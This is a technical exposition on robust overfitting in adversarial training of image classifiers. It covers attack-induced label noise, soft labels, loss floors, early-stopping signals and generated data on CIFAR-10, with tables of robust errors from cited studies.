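### How an attack can make a correct label wrong

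Robust overfitting is severe on CIFAR-10, even though few of its labels are wrong. Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Label Noise in Adversarial Training*, argued that the attack itself creates label noise. An attack may make a picture of a cat look slightly more like a dog, but training still labels it "cat" with full certainty.

Let f(x) be the true probability that an image x belongs to the class on its label. The derivation has three steps:

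1. The attacker moves the image a distance ρ in the direction that lowers f fastest. If L is the local Lipschitz constant of f, and its curvature within the attack radius lies between h₁ > 0 and h₂, then the true label distribution shifts by at least (ρ/2)·(1 − f(x))·h₁/L − (ρ²/4)·h₂. The shift is the largest change in the probability of any set of labels.
2. The trainer copies the label from the clean image, so the recorded labels still follow the old distribution. The mismatch between recorded and true labels is therefore as large as the shift.
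3. Averaging over n training images, and allowing for sampling fluctuations, gives the following bound with probability at least 1 − δ:

share of wrong labels ≥ (ρ/2)·(1 − q)·h₁/L − (ρ²/4)·h₂ − √(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

Here q is the data quality, the average probability of the recorded class given the clean image. For small attacks, the bound grows with the attack radius and with the ambiguity of the images. If every clean image is unambiguous, q is 1 and the bound is not positive, so the theorem does not show that attacks on such images create noise. Nobody knows the curvature of f for real photographs, so the formula can't give a noise level for CIFAR-10.

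### Why this is not the noise level in the law of robustness

In the run by Rice and colleagues, the best stopping point came early, at a robust training error of about 42%. Noise from the attack could explain this, but the human error on attacked images in the study by Bartoldson and colleagues was only about 9.5%. Training until the robust training error fell to 9.5% would mean stopping much too late.

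The two kinds of noise also have different definitions. While σ² measures how much the recorded label varies for a given input, Dong, Liu and Shang measure the mismatch between the recorded label and the label the attacked image should have. Suppose an attack changes every cat picture so that one person in ten would call it a dog, but the recorded label is still +1 for all of them. By the second measure, a tenth of the labels are wrong. But the variance of the recorded label is zero, so a model can fit every label without memorizing anything by outputting +1 for all attacked cats, though it will be overconfident.

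An attack adds to σ² only if it can make images of different classes, such as a cat and a dog, look nearly the same, so that the recorded label can no longer be determined from the attacked image. Sanyal and colleagues cite evidence that the classes in common image datasets are well separated. If images of different classes are always more than 2ρ apart, attacks add nothing to σ², and the law does not imply that fitting the attacked images takes more parameters.

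The law also assumes that the training inputs are independent draws from a fixed distribution. In adversarial training, the attacked images depend on the network's current parameters and change at every step, so applying the law to them requires a new proof.

Label noise makes a trained network depend more on the particular training set. Dong, Liu and Shang suggest that a larger network may reduce this dependence, which would partly explain why robust networks need to be large, but they did not test this explanation.

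### Attack radius, image quality and very long training

Dong, Liu and Shang attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, using an adversarially trained network, and then ran ordinary training on the altered images to separate the effect of label noise from the rest of adversarial training. With an attack radius of 16/255, test error rose markedly late in training. It did not rise when they trained on the original images or on images with random Gaussian noise of up to 80/255. Overfitting therefore doesn't require attacks that adapt to the network during training, and random pixel changes are not enough to cause it.

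In full adversarial training, overfitting was milder with smaller attack radii, as the theory predicts. It was also milder when the training set contained only the images that a group of networks classified most confidently. That result is harder to interpret, because such images are easy to classify as well as unambiguous.

They also trained networks of several widths for far longer than usual, at a fixed learning rate. In a 28-layer Wide ResNet with a width factor of 5, the robust test error fell, rose, and began to fall again after about 1,000 epochs. In a medium-sized network it fell and then rose, and in a small one it only fell. Nakkiran and colleagues had seen the same patterns in ordinary training with many wrong labels. On this view, robust overfitting is the early part of a longer double descent. The small network didn't need early stopping, perhaps because it couldn't fit the noise.

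### Memorizing random labels under attack

In *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2021) gave CIFAR-10 images completely random labels and trained a Wide ResNet with 37 million parameters at a radius of 8/255. The network reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the training images with TRADES but failed to learn the labels with plain adversarial training.

Plain adversarial training failed to fit the random labels because of the training process, since TRADES fitted them with the same architecture. In plain adversarial training, a small change to the weights also changes the attacks, so the gradient can change abruptly. TRADES avoids this early on because its loss on clean images dominates at first. Plain adversarial training also fitted the random labels when Dong, Xu and colleagues started it with the loss on clean images and gradually shifted to the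 loss on attacked images.

This network's parameter count is about 24% of nd if every pixel value counts as a dimension. So in practice, a network can fit pure noise robustly at its training points with fewer than nd parameters. This does not contradict the law, because the law does not specify the constants and concerns the network's steepest slope anywhere, not just at the training points.

The gap between training and test accuracy grew steadily with the share of random labels, as expected if noise drives overfitting. But smoothness predicted this gap poorly. Some networks trained on random labels had a smaller product of layer stretch factors, relative to their margins, than networks trained on the true labels.

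When networks are trained on the true labels, Dong, Xu and colleagues attribute robust overfitting to one-hot labels, which assign probability 1 to the recorded class and 0 to all others. An image near the boundary between two classes should get a less certain prediction when attacked, but a one-hot label pushes the network toward complete confidence. They found that two networks trained from different random starting points had trouble with largely the same images, with a rank correlation of 0.85 between their losses. This suggests that the difficulty comes from the data rather than from chance during training.

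### Training on softer labels

If overconfident labels cause robust overfitting, less confident ones should reduce it. Dong, Xu and colleagues compared several ways of softening labels on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and a radius of 8/255. The simplest is label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the recorded class to all the others equally. Temporal ensembling keeps the one-hot label but penalizes predictions that differ from the running average of the network's earlier predictions for the same image. Self-adaptive training makes such an average part of the label, and distillation uses the predictions of other networks. The table gives robust errors under AutoAttack.

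| Training method | Best checkpoint | Final checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| One-hot labels | 52.3% | 58.2% |
| Label smoothing | 51.0% | 55.6% |
| Temporal ensembling | 49.4% | 50.4% |
| Self-adaptive training | 49.8% | 50.3% |
| Distillation with weight averaging | 49.6% | 50.2% |

Smoothing all labels equally removed only a small part of the overfitting. Labels based on a model's predictions removed most of it, presumably because they are softer for ambiguous images and indicate which other classes are plausible.

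Dong, Liu and Shang came even closer to removing the gap. They trained one network adversarially, then mixed its predictions with the original labels to train a second one. They chose the softness of the predictions and the mixing proportions by minimizing the loss on attacked validation images. On CIFAR-10, the robust error was 51.0% at the best checkpoint and 51.2% at the last, compared with 52.7% and 58.6% for one-hot labels. On CIFAR-100, the difference between the two checkpoints shrank from 5.0 points to 0.1.

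*Soften to Defend* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2024) presents a later method of the same kind, which takes soft labels from the running average of the network's own predictions on clean and attacked images. The method reached a robust error as low as 43.6% and reduced the generalization gap to 0.4 points.

Soft labels do not always help. Lee and Chung trained students with five distillation methods and two teachers. On the images that the student could not learn to classify under attack, one teacher's predictions were almost certain and the other's were very uncertain. Between their peak and the end of training, students lost an average of 7.2 points of robust accuracy with the first teacher and 0.5 points with the second. Their final robust errors under AutoAttack averaged 59.3% and 49.4%, respectively.

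In another experiment, they replaced up to a fifth of the learnable images in a CIFAR-10 subset with unlearnable ones. Overfitting grew with the share of unlearnable images, except when the teacher was uncertain about them. Larger networks can learn many of these images, so soft labels may also work by not forcing a network to fit images whose useful features it can't represent. The success of soft labels therefore doesn't prove that the labels are noisy.

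### Training examples with small loss

Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Overfitting of Adversarial Training and Beyond*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict the noise explanation. They repeated adversarial training on CIFAR-10 while leaving out examples with losses in certain ranges. The network still overfitted when they removed large-loss examples at epoch 100, just before overfitting usually begins, but not when they left out small-loss examples throughout training. They suggest that as the network becomes more robust, attacks on some images become too weak to be useful for training, and continuing to fit these images does harm.

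*Boundary Adversarial Examples Against Adversarial Overfitting* (2022) reports that, for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the share of training images with a loss below 0.5 grew to over 40% after the learning rate dropped. That is more than 20,000 images, far more than the number of wrong labels the dataset can have.

The two explanations overlap, because an image the network has just memorized also has a small loss. Yu, Han and colleagues found that most of the harm came from images whose loss became small only after the learning rate dropped. In *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) tracked the 10,000 hardest and 10,000 easiest CIFAR-10 training images through this drop. Robust accuracy on the hard images started to rise at the drop, just as robust test accuracy began to fall, while accuracy on the easy images stayed the same. Leaving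 out an image whenever its loss is small may therefore work by keeping the network from fully memorizing it.

The results on large losses are harder to reconcile. Lee, Lee and colleagues improved robust test accuracy by dropping hard images after epoch 100, but Yu, Han and colleagues found that removing large-loss images at the same point did not stop overfitting. Lee, Lee and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the network had misclassified an image during training, while Yu, Han and colleagues used the image's current loss. Moderately difficult images might also be enough to cause overfitting after the hardest ones are gone. The cause of overfitting was still under debate in 2025, when *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* added an explanation based on the features of whole classes.

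As a remedy, Yu, Han and colleagues tried to keep every example's loss above a floor. They chose the floor by experiment, and on CIFAR-10 it was 1.5, which corresponds to a probability of about 22% for the correct class. The method resembles Bubeck and Sellke's proposal applied to each example separately, except that their proposal sets the floor from a noise level. In the better version of the method, when the loss on some examples falls below the floor, the trainer shifts the weights to raise it before computing the next update.

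They tested this on two architectures, so their results also show how the advantage of larger networks changes once overfitting is gone. The table gives robust errors on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at a radius of 8/255.

| Training and checkpoint | ResNet-18 | 34-layer Wide ResNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training, final | 57.9% | 53.9% | 4.0 points |
| Plain adversarial training, best | 52.0% | 47.9% | 4.1 points |
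| With the loss floor, final | 49.7% | 45.4% | 4.2 points |

The larger network is about 4 points ahead in every row. If its advantage came mainly from fitting noise more smoothly, it should have shrunk when early stopping or the loss floor prevented overfitting. The comparison covers only two architectures, but the result counts against the strong reading of Bubeck and Sellke's claim.

### Detecting when a network starts to fit noise

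Someone who wants to stop training at the noise level usually doesn't know that level. Yuan, Feng and Liu (2025), in *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data*, proposed Label Wave, a stopping rule that needs neither the noise level nor held-out images. After each epoch, it counts the training images whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. It then averages this count over several recent epochs and selects the model at the first minimum of that average.

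The rule works because fitting wrong labels disturbs other predictions. While a network learns the general pattern, its predictions become more stable and the count falls. When it begins to fit mislabelled images in earnest, its predictions on correctly labelled images also become unstable, and the count rises. In a ResNet-18, the count stopped falling and began to rise close to the point where test error was lowest.

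Yuan and colleagues developed the rule for ordinary training on mislabelled data. It might fail in adversarial training because robust overfitting often begins when the learning rate drops, and smaller steps also make predictions change less. The count of changed predictions could therefore keep falling just as the network starts to overfit.

Yu, Li and colleagues found another possible warning sign within adversarial training. In a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weight gradient of the adversarial loss stayed nearly constant in length until the learning rate dropped. It then grew unevenly until the end of training, while the gap between training and test accuracy widened. Ordinary networks show similar growth when they memorize many wrong labels, whereas their gradients can shrink to zero with clean labels. The researchers took this similarity as evidence that adversarial training memorizes noise.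 They did not use the growth as a stopping rule, and it would give little advance warning because it began at about the same time as the overfitting.

### Large numbers of generated images

More data can make early stopping almost unnecessary. Wang, Pang and colleagues trained a 28-layer Wide ResNet with 37 million parameters on CIFAR-10, with and without 20 million images generated by a diffusion model. Each epoch consisted of 50,000 images in both cases. Without the generated images, the best checkpoint of a 400-epoch run came at epoch 86, and the robust error under AutoAttack rose from 45.4% there to 55.1% at the end. With them, the best checkpoint came at epoch 370, and the robust error was 36.3% there and 36.2% at the end. Training with the generated images for 2,400 epochs lowered the error to 32.7%, again with almost no difference between the best and last checkpoints.

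They also varied the number of generated images while keeping the length of training at 400 epochs:

| Generated images | Best epoch | Robust error, best | Robust error, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91 | 45.6% | 54.7% |
| 50,000 | 171 | 44.3% | 51.2% |
| 100,000 | 274 | 41.2% | 46.6% |
| 200,000 | 365 | 40.1% | 40.9% |
| 500,000 | 395 | 37.2% | 37.2% |
| 50 million | 395 | 35.5% | 35.5% |

By 500,000 images, overfitting had disappeared and the best checkpoint had improved by more than 8 points. Early stopping prevents the late loss of robustness, but it can't provide the information in the extra images.

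Overfitting disappeared even though the network trained on each image many times. With a set of 500,000 generated images, of which each epoch used 35,000, it trained on each one about 28 times. In the 2,400-epoch run, a fifth of each epoch consisted of original photographs, so the network trained on each of these about 480 times. Without generated images, it had started to overfit after fewer than 90 passes. The number of different images that the network has to fit at once seems to matter more than how often it trains on each one.

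The law of robustness suggests why. Rearranged, its simplified form limits how far below the noise level a model with a given p and L can fit:

ε ≲ σL·√(p/(nd)).

At fixed p and L, 400 times as much data reduces the largest possible ε by a factor of 20. Suppose the careless annotator labelled images the size of CIFAR-10's, and a network with 37 million parameters had L = 1. Under the formula, ignoring constants, its training error could fall from the noise level of 0.36 to about 0.07 with 50,000 images, but only to about 0.345 with 20 million. If the effective dimension were 40, the formula would put no limit on how far the training error could fall with 50,000 images, and a limit of about 0.23 with 20 million. A large enough dataset can therefore keep a smooth network's training error near the noise level without early stopping.

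The formula does not rule out a steep network that fits the noise, and 37 million parameters may be enough for one even with 20 million images. But adversarial training discourages steepness near the training images, so fitting the noise becomes harder as the dataset grows. Consistent with this, accuracy on the training set fell and accuracy on the test set rose as Wang, Pang and colleagues added generated images.

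Soft labels also matter less when data are plentiful. With a million generated images, label smoothing lowered the robust error by at most 0.5 points. With only the original images, Dong, Xu and colleagues had found an improvement of 1.3 points at the best checkpoint and 2.6 at the end of training.

Generated data remain useful in newer training methods. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) combines them with a technique that trains the classifier to match a diffusion model's internal representations. Using both consistently improved robustness on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, and their effects were complementary.

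Wang, Pang and colleagues attribute the small gains beyond 500,000 images to the network's limited capacity, which is why they used a larger network for their best results. Short training also limited the gains, since the same network improved by 3.5 points when they extended training on 20 million images from 400 to 2,400 epochs. But when both networks trained on 50 million images, the larger one had a robust error of 29.3%, compared with 32.8% for the smaller one, even though neither had much to gain from early stopping.
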